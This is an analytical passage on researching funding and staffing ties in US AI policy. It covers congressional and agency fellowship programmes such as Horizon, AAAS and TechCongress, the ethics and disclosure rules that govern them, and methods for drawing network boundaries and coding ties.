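Horizon could pass either version of the test, because it takes no policy positions. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the first fellows, did have policy aims. The manual doesn't say whether a fellow is "affiliated" with a donor to the sponsor. If the answer is no, as seems natural, passing the money through a separate nonprofit keeps the fellow within the letter of the rule. The ban on undue advantage for special interests is broad enough to cover a donor, but the manual doesn't explain how to measure undue advantage.

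The exception for knowledge is also generous, because what a fellow learns can be very valuable to the sponsor. Sandia National Laboratories, which works mostly on nuclear weapons, sent Matthew Allen to the House Homeland Security Committee. POGO found a report in which he wrote that one reason for such placements was to have an employee who could turn the political landscape into opportunities for the lab.

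Enforcement falls on the member. The manual says House rules technically can't bind people who aren't House employees, and recommends that offices get fellows to agree to behave in a way that reflects well on the House. The past cases it describes involve volunteers and unofficial advisers. In the most serious case, a member let a former chief of staff manage his schedule for 18 months after she resigned.

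The House doesn't require anyone to disclose a fellow's pay or where it comes from. When POGO looked for House records in 2016, there were none to review. The sponsor's written confirmation may be in the office's files, but researchers can't use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to request it because the Act doesn't cover Congress. They have to rely on what the programme, the office or the fellow chooses to publish.

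### The Senate: a public form with gaps

The Senate restricts fellows according to who funds them. If a single company, individual or industry provides most of the funding for a fellow's pay or expenses, the fellow may not work on issues related to that funder's interests, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*. This comes closer to Horizon's situation than the House rule does, because most of Open Philanthropy's money came from one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna. (The Senate manual that POGO quoted had "the individual company or industry", without a comma, which could be read as leaving out wealthy individuals.)

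Whether the rule applied to Horizon's fellows depends partly on how much of Horizon's money came from the couple, which Zwetsloot did not tell Bordelon. It also depends on whether the committee would trace money back through two organisations, and on whether a donor's "interest" includes a cause as well as an investment. The supervising senator, who gains a free member of staff, decides whether the programme is mainly educational and so whether the arrangement is allowed.

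Paragraph 6 of Senate Rule 41 requires reports on anyone who works for a Senate office for more than four weeks, normally for at least eight hours a week, and is paid by a source other than the US government. The senator in charge must file them on Form 41.6, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services*. The first report is due within a week of the fellow passing the four-week mark, others are due on the last day of each calendar quarter, and a final one is due within a week of the fellow's departure. A fellow who served from May 1 to April 30 would be the subject of six reports, so counting forms would greatly overstate the number of fellows.

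The form gives:

- the names of the fellow and the supervising senator
- the office and the approximate hours worked each week
- the amount or rate of pay
- the name and address of the organisation that provides it
- the start date and, on the final report, the end date

A committee fellow's supervisor is the chair if the fellow works for the majority, or the senior minority senator if the fellow works for the minority. The form therefore shows which side of the committee a fellow served, which a programme's own list may leave out. It has no question about what the fellow works on, so nobody could tell from the form alone that Senator Young's fellow dealt with biosecurity.

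The forms are public, but in 2016 they were not online, and POGO's researchers had to read them at the Senate Office of Public Records during business hours. The U.S. Senate website lists the office in room 144 of the Hart Building, although a 2021 guide for Senate administrators lists room 232. Researchers can also ask for Form 41.4, on which full-time fellows who stay more than 90 days agree to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Executive branch employees on loan to the Senate sign Form 41.3 instead, which is not public.

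Compliance has been poor. POGO reviewed all 2,014 forms on file on April 22, 2016, and found that about 27% omitted the source of the fellow's pay and about 24% omitted the amount. Some of these omissions may be legitimate, because a final report needs only the two names and the end date, and POGO doesn't say whether it excluded those reports.

Its comparison with fellowship alumni lists is more informative. IEEE-USA listed 87 congressional fellows since 1974. A little under half had served in Senate offices, and 76% of those Senate fellows had no form on file. Some forms might be missing because they were old, but that wouldn't explain Bartolo's, since that fellowship had ended only the year before. Senator Ron Wyden's office filed 82 forms between 1997 and 2000 and then none until 2011, although it had at least one fellow during the gap. POGO returned to the subject in *Congress Still Fails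 to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*.

These gaps can bias a network map. POGO noted that it found most of the apparent conflicts because the offices had filed their forms. An office that follows the rules will therefore seem to have more outside ties than one that ignores them, and a missing form doesn't mean that an office had no fellow.

A fellow can complete the form correctly without naming the original funder. Fellows must give their "sponsoring service or organization", so a Horizon fellow can write "Horizon Institute for Public Service" and leave out Open Philanthropy. The problem predates Horizon. AAAS places fellows for several scientific societies, and some of those fellows named AAAS as the source of their pay while others named the society. Robert Perret, a fellow in Senator Harry Reid's office in the late 1990s, named the regents of the University of California as his source.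 Reid later said Perret had come from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the university managed.

The forms for Horizon's first fellows are also worth checking because any that date from before Horizon could pay fellows directly may list a different payer.

### Federal agencies: the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act doesn't cover fellows in congressional offices, although Bordelon wrote that it lets nonprofits such as Horizon pay fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government", and the Washington Examiner made the same claim about Congress in 2025. The Act allows assignments to a "Federal agency", which the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* defines as an executive agency, a military department, a federal court or one of several named bodies. Those in the legislative branch include the Library of Congress,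 the Congressional Budget Office and the defunct Office of Technology Assessment, but not the offices of members or committees.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal civil service, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch. But a senator's office has little in common with the Congressional Budget Office, and congressional fellowships already have their own basis in the ethics rules. Anyone who relied on the error would look for assignment agreements for Senate fellows and might never hear of Form 41.6.

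#### Who qualifies and who pays

Congress designed the Act largely for exchanges with state and local governments, but the U.S. Code's *Assignments to and from States* applies the same rules to people on loan from universities and other eligible organisations. A nonprofit is eligible if one of its principal functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Federally funded research centres also qualify. AI companies do not, so their employees can't join an agency by this route without first moving to an eligible employer.

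The employee must also have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the home organisation, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022). This requirement is awkward for a fellowship that hires people in order to place them. The agreement for each assignment should show how the agency dealt with it. Some agency fellows may come in by another route. In his letter to the Commerce Department, released by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz also asked about visiting scientists and "special government employees", who are temporary advisers.

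An assignment can last up to two years, and the head of the agency can extend it by up to two more. Legally, it is either an appointment, in which the person joins the agency's payroll, or a detail, in which the person stays on the home organisation's payroll and the agency may reimburse all, part or none of the cost. All four agencies that GAO reviewed (the departments of Defense and Energy, the General Services Administration and NASA) used only details.

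GAO looked at 53 agreements and found that agencies most often reimbursed all or most of a person's salary and benefits. Press coverage tends to assume that the outside organisation pays, and Cruz described the arrangement as a source of talent "at no cost". GAO's sample wasn't designed to represent the whole government, but it is enough to show that a salary tie under the Act, like Buchanan's, needs two entries, one for the organisation that issues the pay and one for whoever ultimately funds it.

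The four agencies told GAO that they took on 519 people between the 2016 and 2020 financial years, though the Defense Department could not provide figures for some of its components. The agencies usually found these people through existing collaborations or personal contacts, and seldom advertised. An assignment may therefore formalise an existing tie, so the agreement's start date can be a poor guide to when two people or organisations became connected.

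#### Conflicts of interest

People on detail are subject to many of the same ethics laws as federal employees. The U.S. Code lists these laws, which include limits on lobbying after the detail ends. The most important for fellows is section 208 of the criminal code, which bars them from taking part in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of the organisation that employs them. For example, someone on loan from a think tank could not help decide whether the agency gave that think tank a grant.

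This is stricter than anything in the congressional rules, because breaking it is a crime. But the law concerns financial interests, so an employer's wish for a particular AI policy isn't enough to trigger it. The investments of the employer's donors also don't automatically count as the employer's own. If a donor's money passes through a nonprofit before it reaches a fellow, the conflict rules in Congress and in the agencies may both fail to cover the donor.

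#### The missing central list

OPM cannot say how many people are on these assignments. The Energy Department told GAO that it had taken in 53 people from fiscal year 2016 to June 2019, while OPM's database showed one. The figures differ because OPM requires agencies to record assignments made by appointment, but not those made by detail, and the agencies used only details.

GAO recommended that OPM collect the missing data. OPM refused, arguing that agencies already kept good records, that reporting them would be a burden, and that it would need new procedures to protect the privacy of people who weren't federal employees. GAO replied that OPM could ask agencies for the figures at regular intervals, as GAO had done. That seems right, since every agency but the Defense Department had answered GAO promptly and in full. OPM's *Appendix* on open recommendations, part of its budget reporting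 for the 2026 financial year, says that OPM still disagrees and plans no action.

That leaves FOIA requests to individual agencies. The document to request is Optional Form 69, the standard assignment agreement, which names both organisations and gives the reason for the assignment, the position description and the division of costs. Invoices would show whether the agency reimbursed the home organisation. The papers certifying a nonprofit as eligible would show when it first qualified, but a different agency may hold them, since one agency's certification is valid at all the others. Answers can take years. The Examiner published the Buchanan records almost four years after the official who brought him in left the White House.

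### Grants, payrolls, disclosures and profiles

The records described so far connect a fellow with a sponsor and a host. Connecting the sponsor with its donors takes grant databases and tax returns. Coefficient Giving publishes a database of its grants with the recipient, amount, date and purpose, but funders decide what to include in such databases and when.

Tax returns are slower and harder to avoid. Most nonprofits file a Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service each year, and private foundations file a Form 990-PF. With an extension, they can file as late as ten and a half months after their financial year ends, so a grant from January 2025 might first appear in a return filed in November 2026. The public copy of a charity's return leaves out its donors' names, so a better place to start looking for Horizon's funders is the donors' own returns, which list their grants. Those returns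 still won't identify the people behind grants from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

Open Philanthropy recommended many grants that Good Ventures paid, so the same grant can appear under both names and be counted twice. Once Horizon has several donors, nobody can tell whose money paid a particular fellow. It is safer to record each donor's share of Horizon's income over several years, because a charity may record a multi-year grant as income in a single year.

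Fellowship rosters and staff biographies are the quickest way to find names. They are also the best check on official records, as POGO's use of the IEEE-USA list shows. Programmes can edit or remove them, so a researcher should save a dated copy. The House publishes its staff spending every quarter, and the U.S. Senate does so twice a year. These payroll records leave out fellows on outside pay, so if one of them appears there later, as the Senate Commerce Committee's Horizon fellow should have done, the entry shows roughly when the office hired them.

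Financial disclosure reports cover assets, outside income and outside positions, but few fellows have to file one. In the Senate, the salary threshold for filing was $132,552 in 2021, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Ethics Certification Officers*, and it rises with federal pay. Horizon's base salary was $113,000 for the 2026 class, according to the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* listing, and even the $130,000 planned for 2027 is below the 2021 threshold. Horizon's new senior fellows will earn enough to have to file if they go to the Senate. In agencies, the position determines whether someone files a public report, a confidential one or none.

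Lobbying reports show which organisations paid lobbyists, on which issues, and whether those lobbyists contacted the House, the Senate or particular agencies, but not which congressional offices. They are more useful for mapping companies and advocacy groups than for mapping fellows, who appear only if they later register as lobbyists.

Profiles on sites such as LinkedIn show a fellow's earlier jobs and sometimes the subject of their work. POGO found no record of Bartolo's time in Casey's office except his profile and his own reports to IEEE-USA. People write their own profiles and may round dates or exaggerate their part in a bill, so a profile is reasonable evidence that someone held a job but weak evidence of what they achieved in it.

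The table sets out what each source can prove. The delays are approximate, and assume that people file on time.

| Source | Tie it proves | Delay | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sponsor's written confirmation | Sponsor to fellow and office | Not published | The office need not release it |
| Senate Form 41.6 | Paying organisation to fellow, and fellow to Senate office, with pay and dates | About five weeks after the start, then quarterly | Missing or incomplete forms; no original funder; no subject of work |
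| IPA agreement, through FOIA | Home organisation to agency, with duties and division of costs | Months to years | Agencies only; no central list; possible redactions |
| OPM workforce data | Employee to agency | Months | Leaves out people on detail |
| Funders' grant databases | Funder to recipient, with amount and purpose | Weeks to months | The funder chooses what to publish |
| Forms 990 and 990-PF | Grant-maker to recipient; organisation to its directors and best-paid staff | Up to 23 months after a grant, sometimes longer | Charities' donors hidden; clients of community foundations hidden |
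| Fellowship rosters and biographies | Fellow to programme, and often to host | Days to months | Programmes can edit them; usually no pay or exact dates |
| Congressional payroll records | Employee to office, with pay | Several months | Leave out fellows on outside pay |
| Lobbying reports | Organisation to lobbyist, issue and chamber or agency | About three weeks after each quarter | No individual congressional offices; small spenders exempt |
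| Financial disclosure reports | Person to assets, outside income and positions | About a month after starting, then yearly | Most fellows earn too little to file; some agency reports confidential |
| Professional profiles | Person to past and present jobs | Days to years | Unchecked; dates often approximate |

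## Choosing whom to include and what to compare them with

A researcher mapping AI safety staff has to decide whose records to collect. TechCongress's published 2026 placements cover 15 fellows. Nine have AI among their listed subjects, and a tenth works on export controls and semiconductors. The other five work on matters such as privacy, energy and the running of committee meetings. Depending on the rule for inclusion, the map could include all 15 fellows, ten of them, or none.

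### Three ways to draw a boundary

Sociologists call the question of whom to include in a network study the boundary specification problem, after Laumann, Marsden and Prensky's *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis* (2021), a reprint of a chapter from 1983. Marin and Wellman (2009), in *Social Network Analysis*, explain the chapter's three approaches with the example of medical researchers who study a heart disease. A study can include everyone who holds a certain position, such as a job in a hospital cardiology department, or everyone who took part in certain events, such as at least two cardiology conferences in three years. It can also start with a few people who publish in a leading journal, add their co-authors, then add those people's co-authors, and so on. Many studies combine these approaches.

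In Washington, each approach would miss different people. Horizon's roster lists positions and is easy to check, but it includes Senator Young's biosecurity fellow and leaves out the TechCongress fellow who works on chip exports. Choosing people through events such as hearings and public consultations includes critics as well as supporters, but junior staff rarely testify, and closed meetings may leave no public list of attendees. Following ties outward can turn up people nobody had thought of, but the result depends heavily on the starting point.

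This is a serious problem when the map starts from a funder, as it did in much of the 2023 coverage. Suppose a researcher starts from Open Philanthropy and adds every organisation it has paid. The funder then has a tie to every other node on the map, while each grantee is tied only to the funder. If the researcher then adds the people whom each grantee pays, a large grantee may have more ties than the funder. But the funder still provides the only route from one grantee's staff to another's, because the researcher hasn't looked for any other. The same procedure would put the Ford Foundation at the centre of a map that started from Ford, so a central position on such a map is no evidence that the funder matters more than other funders do.

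Working backwards from Horizon instead shows 11 funders, which gave it $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, according to tax filings collected by Grantable, a grant-search service. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or about 39%. Another 58% came through the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, all of which pass on money for donors whom the filings don't name. Moskovitz and Tuna could be among those donors, so their real share may be well above 39%. A map that followed Good Ventures' grants outward would show Horizon with one donor and leave out this uncertainty.

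### A rule for AI safety

A better rule ignores grants when deciding which organisations and staff to include, and uses them only to draw ties afterwards. One workable version is:

- **Organisations.** Include an organisation if, since January 2022, it has at least twice testified, published, commented or lobbied on federal policy towards severe harm from advanced AI, including safety tests, licensing and chip export controls. Also include it if it has paid for anyone to work on AI policy in a congressional office or federal agency.
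- **People.** Include anyone who has held a post in that period, in government or at an included organisation, with AI policy among its duties.
- **Funders.** Look up all the donors of each included organisation and add those that supplied at least 5% of its income. Don't go on to add the donors' other grantees.

The policy subject has to be narrower than AI in general. *Generative Influence*, a report by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 1,024 organisations that lobbied on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025. Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association were among the 30 with the most lobbyists. A map that included all 1,024 would describe American business more than AI safety.

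The start date and the 5% threshold are arbitrary, and they affect every centrality score because they determine who is included. A researcher should try other values and report whether the findings change. At 5%, only four of Horizon's 11 recorded funders stay on the map, and three of those four are the organisations that pass on other people's money.

A think tank that takes Open Philanthropy's money and argues that catastrophic risk is a distraction belongs on the map, because it works on the same policy question. If the researcher left out every such grantee, the remaining ones would all agree with the funder, and readers could easily conclude that the funder had bought their agreement. A grantee that works only on malaria does not belong on the map, regardless of the size of its grant.

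For the same reason, a Horizon fellow who is sceptical of effective altruism should be on the map if their job involves AI policy. The researcher can record the fellow's published views in a separate column. Using those views to decide whom to include would make it impossible to test whether Horizon selects people for their beliefs.

RAND has many donors, and if the whole organisation were one node, Open Philanthropy would appear to have a tie to every RAND analyst, including those who study housing or army logistics. A better node would be RAND's AI researchers, with each donor's share of their funding recorded where RAND discloses it. Marin and Wellman make a similar point about university departments, whose full-time, visiting and emeritus staff have very different connections to the department. They recommend measuring those connections instead of sorting people into members and non-members.

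Some people's only tie to the network is a past grant, and there may soon be many of them. Horizon's Career Accelerator, a part-time remote programme, offers grants of up to $100,000 to people who want to move into AI policy. Its first two cohorts had more than 60 participants and shared about $400,000, an average of less than $7,000 each, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Horizon plans to take at least 100 participants a year. Someone who received a grant in 2025 and went back to a software company should stay off the map. If they later take a job on AI policy in a Senate office, they should be added because of the job, and the old grant should be recorded as a tie with its date.

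The rule also covers the fellow who accounts for the difference between TechCongress' 16 arrivals and 15 placements in 2026. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists him, a computer scientist with a background in national security, without an office. He has a tie to TechCongress but doesn't yet count as congressional staff.

### Six Senate fellows with corporate donors

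To find out whether Horizon is unusual, a researcher needs to apply the same rule to programmes with different donors. The most useful comparison comes from Bordelon, the reporter who described Open Philanthropy's network in October 2023. Seven weeks later, he reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six new AI fellows in the Senate through AAAS.

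Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, came up with the idea of a special cohort of AAAS fellows. He still advised Microsoft's chief executive and was a strategic adviser to OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023 he told Sudip Parikh, the head of AAAS, that the next class of fellows after that year's would not start until September 2024. Congress would therefore have no specialists to advise it while it was considering AI legislation. Parikh agreed to add the cohort, and AAAS had it running within about two months. Mundie wrote to friends, many of whom ran technology companies, to ask for contributions, and put in a small amount of his own money.

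The six fellows started in October. Five had PhDs, and two had worked for large technology companies. They went to the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly, and to the Senate Banking Committee. Heinrich and Rounds already had Horizon fellows.

The five companies supplied about 35% of the money, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. Horizon, one of the nonprofits, contributed $150,000 because Zwetsloot considered the need for AI expertise in Congress urgent. He described the money as leftover general funds.

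Julia MacKenzie, the chief programme officer at AAAS, said the companies could not influence which fellows it chose or where it placed them. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI also said they had no part in selection, training or placement. AAAS added that its wider fellowship that year depended mostly on the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits, and that none of the five companies had paid for it. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative and had not discussed the plan with the companies he worked with. OpenAI confirmed that he had not acted on its behalf, while Microsoft declined to comment.

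These assurances cover individual fellows and offices, but not the decision to create an AI cohort, aim it at Congress and start it that autumn. The idea for that came from a man who advised two of the donors. Donors may care more about such decisions than about which of several well-qualified scientists gets a place.

Tim Stretton of POGO made the same objection to these fellows as to Horizon's. He said most people would worry if Bank of America or Chase paid for staff on the Banking Committee. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, said technology companies had long used their money to tilt policy in their favour. Mundie replied that good policy on a new technology requires talking to the people building it. That is a better reason to invite engineers to testify than to let their employers help pay congressional staff.

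The host offices said little. A spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Banking Committee, said the senator would always stand up to industry. An aide to Wyden said the senator sets his office's direction on technology, and that outside fellowships were essential for recruiting experts while Congress was so short of money. The aide added that Wyden would prefer to have enough funding to need fewer fellows. The offices of Heinrich, Rounds, Cassidy and Kelly did not answer Bordelon's questions.

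The AAAS fellows had a shorter path to an AI company than Horizon fellows usually did. In Heinrich's office, the Horizon fellow was four ties from Anthropic, while the AAAS fellow was two ties from OpenAI, with only AAAS in between.

The cohort also shows why the choice of starting funder matters. A researcher who followed money outward from Open Philanthropy would find these six fellows through Horizon's $150,000, while one who started from Microsoft would find the same six through Microsoft's own contribution. Either could present the fellows as evidence of a single funder's reach.

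### TechCongress and the other programmes

Travis Moore founded TechCongress so that Congress would not have to rely on industry for technical advice. As legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman, he had to work out Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill and found nobody in Congress who could answer his technical questions. He told Bordelon that he went to a large technology company instead, which made him deeply uncomfortable.

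The programme's first money came from the technology industry, through the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. TechCongress now refuses corporate donations and says that no funder provides more than 20% of its budget. Impala's *TechCongress Foundation*, a summary of its finances, shows a 2024 budget of about $2.9 million and one grant that year of more than $1.3 million, or about 45% of the budget. The grant probably covers several years, as other grants to TechCongress do. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists two grants of $450,000 that run for 36 and 40 months, and the Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* (2024) lists $250,000 for 24 months. Spread over three years, $1.3 million would come to about 15% of the budget each year, which is within the 20% limit.

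In 2023 Moore said that he avoided fellowships on a single technology, and that an applicant who wanted to work only on AI was a red flag. In 2024 TechCongress announced an AI Safety Fellowship, which offered $190,000 for 12 months in the executive branch, with the departments of Commerce, State, Homeland Security and Energy as possible hosts. TechCongress promised to run it only once, as a stopgap that would show agencies why they should hire such people themselves. Even so, by mid-2024 a programme intended to be general was placing people specifically in AI safety.

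TechCongress's congressional fellowship remains small and broad. TechCongress (2025) reported 14 fellows that year and hoped to recruit 20 for 2026, but it got 16. Of the 15 who have offices, eight work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee as a whole. At least five of the 16 have worked for large technology companies, including Google, Meta and Intel, so the fellowship has ties to industry even though TechCongress refuses corporate money. TechCongress also lists support for a 2023 AI bill by Republican Senator John Thune among its fellows' achievements, so Horizon was not the only programme whose fellows worked on AI legislation.

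InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation*, a critical profile, points to Moore's Democratic background and to early support from two organisations it calls left of centre, New America and the Ford Foundation. But the profile also lists Thune and Tom Cotton among past hosts, along with Nancy Pelosi and Elizabeth Warren.

Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, may be the closest parallel to Open Philanthropy. Bordelon reported that Schmidt Futures and the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, were paying for technology staff at the White House and federal agencies. As with Horizon, a technology billionaire's money reached government staff through a nonprofit. Bordelon did not say how many staff they paid for, so it is hard to judge whether Schmidt's network was larger than Moskovitz's.

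The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation was much more open about its sponsors. In 2023 it had two technology fellows, one with Representative Barbara Lee, "presented by" Google, and one with Representative Bennie Thompson, "presented by" Facebook. Both companies said they had no say in the choice of fellows or offices. Zach Graves, then executive director of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology think tank, compared the arrangement to the logos on racing cars and called it almost certainly unethical, though probably legal. Better disclosure would answer David Skaggs's accusation that Horizon hid its donor, but Graves would still object to companies paying for fellows who work on issues in which those companies have an interest.

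Graves was more positive about AAAS and TechCongress, which he considered a useful stopgap. His foundation has since become a partner of Horizon. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertises a joint workshop whose past participants have gone on to the Horizon Fellowship and the foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. The foundation would be hard to place on a map that sorted organisations into the network and its critics.

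Two other programmes use the word "fellowship" but place nobody in government. The R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* consists of six Thursday evenings of drinks, presentations and off-the-record discussion for existing congressional staff. R Street describes its approach as market-oriented. The *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) offers $21,000 for three months of supervised research, with a possible part-time version for government staff. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) shows 16 fellows. In 2024, Cruz wanted GovAI investigated as a foreign organisation. It is now an American charity with a British subsidiary and an office in Washington.

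The government also runs its own programme, the Presidential Innovation Fellows. MeriTalk reported that the 2026 class has 17 technologists at 10 federal agencies.

| Programme | Latest size | Main sources of money | Hosts | Party of congressional hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 35 fellows in 2026 | Good Ventures, about 39% of recorded grants in 2022–24; most of the rest from unnamed donors | Congress, White House, agencies, think tanks | 9 Republican, 6 Democratic (2025) |
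| AAAS AI cohort | 6 fellows in 2025–26 | Five companies, about 35% in 2023; foundations, nonprofits and individuals | Five senators and one Senate committee (2023) | 4 Democratic, 2 Republican (2023) |
| AAAS, all fellows | 148 in 2025–26, of whom 38 in Congress | Federal government, science foundations, nonprofits | Mostly agencies | No count |
| TechCongress | 16 fellows in 2026, 15 with offices | Foundations; no corporate money | House and Senate | 8 Democratic, 6 Republican, 1 unstated |
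| Schmidt Futures | Unknown | Eric Schmidt | White House and agencies | Does not apply |
| Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, technology fellows | 2 in 2023 | Google and Facebook | Two House members | 2 Democratic |
| R Street | Six evening sessions in 2026 | R Street | None; existing staff attend | Open to both parties |
| GovAI, Washington | 16 fellows in summer 2026 | GovAI | GovAI's own office | Does not apply |
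| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 17 in 2026 | Federal government | 10 agencies | Does not apply |

The party balances don't show much. Horizon's hosts lean Republican and TechCongress' lean Democratic, but two placements could reverse either lead. Republicans have also controlled both chambers since January 2025, so their committee staffs have more places for fellows.

### Fellows beside staff and lobbyists

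About 30 congressional fellows work on AI, if we include six from AAAS, the ten TechCongress fellows who deal with AI or chips, and all 15 Horizon fellows in the 2025 count. Adding the other AAAS and TechCongress fellows in Congress brings the total to 68.

If all 435 voting House members filled the 18 permanent staff positions they are allowed, they would employ 7,830 people, not counting committee or Senate staff. The 30 AI fellows would be about 0.4% of that number, and all 68 fellows less than 1%. These percentages understate the fellows' importance, since very few congressional staff specialise in AI. One fellow could well be the only person in an office who has ever trained a model.

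AI lobbyists outnumber AI fellows in Congress by more than 100 to one. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI issues at least once in 2025, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Microsoft had 63, Google 45, IBM 41 and Nvidia 28, although these counts may overlap because one lobbyist can work for several clients. Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic both broke their own spending records in early 2026. By comparison, Horizon's recorded grants averaged about $10 million a year between 2022 and 2024, and that money also paid for fellows outside Congress.

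This comparison has problems too. Most of these lobbyists deal with many other issues, and some mentioned AI only once. Public Citizen campaigns for AI regulation, so it has an interest in a large total, though its keyword search would also have missed lobbyists who described their work in vaguer terms. The lobbyists also don't all want the same thing. More importantly, they have to ask for a meeting, while a fellow works in the office every day. The numbers therefore don't show who has more influence, but they make it hard to believe that a few dozen fellows had taken over Washington.

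### What is still unusual about Horizon

Before Horizon existed, it was already common for outside funders to pay government technologists and for donors to have an interest in the fellows' work. The AAAS cohort and the Black Caucus fellows raise a clearer conflict of interest over direct corporate funding than Horizon does. Anyone who accepts Stretton's standard should object to all of them, as he does, and would need a further reason to object only to Horizon.

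Horizon's concentrated funding is the best candidate for what sets it apart from the other fellowships. Good Ventures, one couple's foundation, supplied at least 39% of Horizon's recorded grants over three years, and Open Philanthropy paid for the first class. By comparison, TechCongress limits any one funder to 20%, and the five companies behind the AAAS cohort together gave about 35%. Horizon may have become less dependent since then. Its 2024 filings show no grant from Good Ventures, but the $11.8 million from 2023 could have been meant to last several years, and most of the 2024 money came from donors who can't be identified.

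Horizon also gives money to its peers, which is less common. Impala's profile of Horizon lists $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to TechCongress, along with the $150,000 to AAAS. For TechCongress, at least, the sum is small beside its other income, and none of the grants gives Horizon control over the recipients' fellows. But they mean that TechCongress and AAAS are not fully independent comparisons. If all three programmes have similar effects on Congress, a shared donor could be part of the reason.

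The claim that Open Philanthropy's reach was unusually wide is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy funded both fellows and think tanks that hosted them, such as RAND and CSET. But Ford and Hewlett fund a great deal of policy research as well as TechCongress, and Schmidt has funded both research and government staff. No one seems to have traced these funders' grants to particular congressional offices as carefully as reporters traced Open Philanthropy's, so its network may look wider mainly because more people have examined it.

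## Coding the ties and calculating centrality, with a worked example

After deciding whom to include, a researcher turns news reports, grant databases and Senate forms into a spreadsheet with one row for each tie. Senator Blumenthal's fellow, for example, takes up three rows, for a past job at OpenAI, a salary from Horizon and a placement in Blumenthal's office. Nearly all the judgement goes into writing the rows, because a computer can then calculate centrality scores from them almost instantly.

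### What to record about each tie

| Type of tie | Direction | Amount | Dates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Funder to recipient | Dollars | Award date and length of the grant | Open Philanthropy to RAND, $5.5 million, April 2023 |
| Salary | Payer to person | Yearly rate | First and last day of pay | Horizon to its fellow in Heinrich's office |
| Placement | Programme to host | Number of fellows | Start and end of the fellowship | Horizon to Young's office |
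| Past job | Former employer to person | None | Start and end of the job | OpenAI to Blumenthal's fellow |
| Board seat | Person to organisation | Pay or shares, if any | Appointment and departure | Luke Muehlhauser to Anthropic |
| Co-authorship | None | Number of joint works | Publication | Two RAND analysts who sign the same report |

Each row also needs its source, or nobody will notice that five rows all rest on one newspaper article.

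A researcher who records start and end dates can tell past jobs from current ones and redraw the network as it stood on any given day. Dates also settle part of the dispute over whether Horizon is separate from Open Philanthropy. The salary rows should name Open Philanthropy as payer until Horizon had its own legal entity and could pay fellows directly, and Horizon after that.

The rest of that dispute is about how independent Horizon became, which can't be settled with a date. In such cases it is best to give each organisation its own node and note the dispute, because merging two nodes later is quick, but splitting a merged node means going back to the sources.

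Some contacts are missing from the map because the source doesn't name them. For example, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott wrote in April 2023 that he had shared his licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. If each of them worked in a different office, including them would give RAND far more congressional contacts than Horizon.

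### People by organisations

Most of these rows join a person to an organisation. Network researchers call such data two-mode because it has two classes of node, with ties only between the classes. Many published maps show only one class, usually people, and draw a tie between any two who share an organisation. *Effects of missing data in social networks* (Kossinets, 2008) illustrates this conversion with seven people in three overlapping groups of three, three and four. Their ten memberships become 11 ties between people, because everyone in a group is now tied to everyone else in it.

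Let *B* be a matrix with a row for each person and a column for each organisation, containing a 1 where the person has belonged to the organisation and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying *B* by its transpose gives the number of organisations each pair of people shares. Multiplying in the other order gives the number of people each pair of organisations shares.

The number of ties grows roughly with the square of the group's size, since *m* people form *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs. Horizon's 27 fellows in 2025 would yield 351 ties, most of which probably reflect real acquaintance because the fellows trained together. The 4,000 alumni of the AAAS fellowships would yield almost eight million, including ties between people who served in the 1970s and people born later. The textbook chapter *Awful errors and how to amend them* warns of links in the data that may not be "meaningful", which would describe most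 of these eight million.

The same thing happens when a researcher collapses the data into ties between organisations. Jason Matheny's career alone would create six ties, one for each pair among CSET, the White House, RAND and Anthropic. The tie between CSET and Anthropic would join two posts he held at different times, with a White House job in between. By contrast, Matheny and Alstott worked together at the White House and later at RAND. On a collapsed map, their connection looks the same as that of two officials who merely had the same employer.

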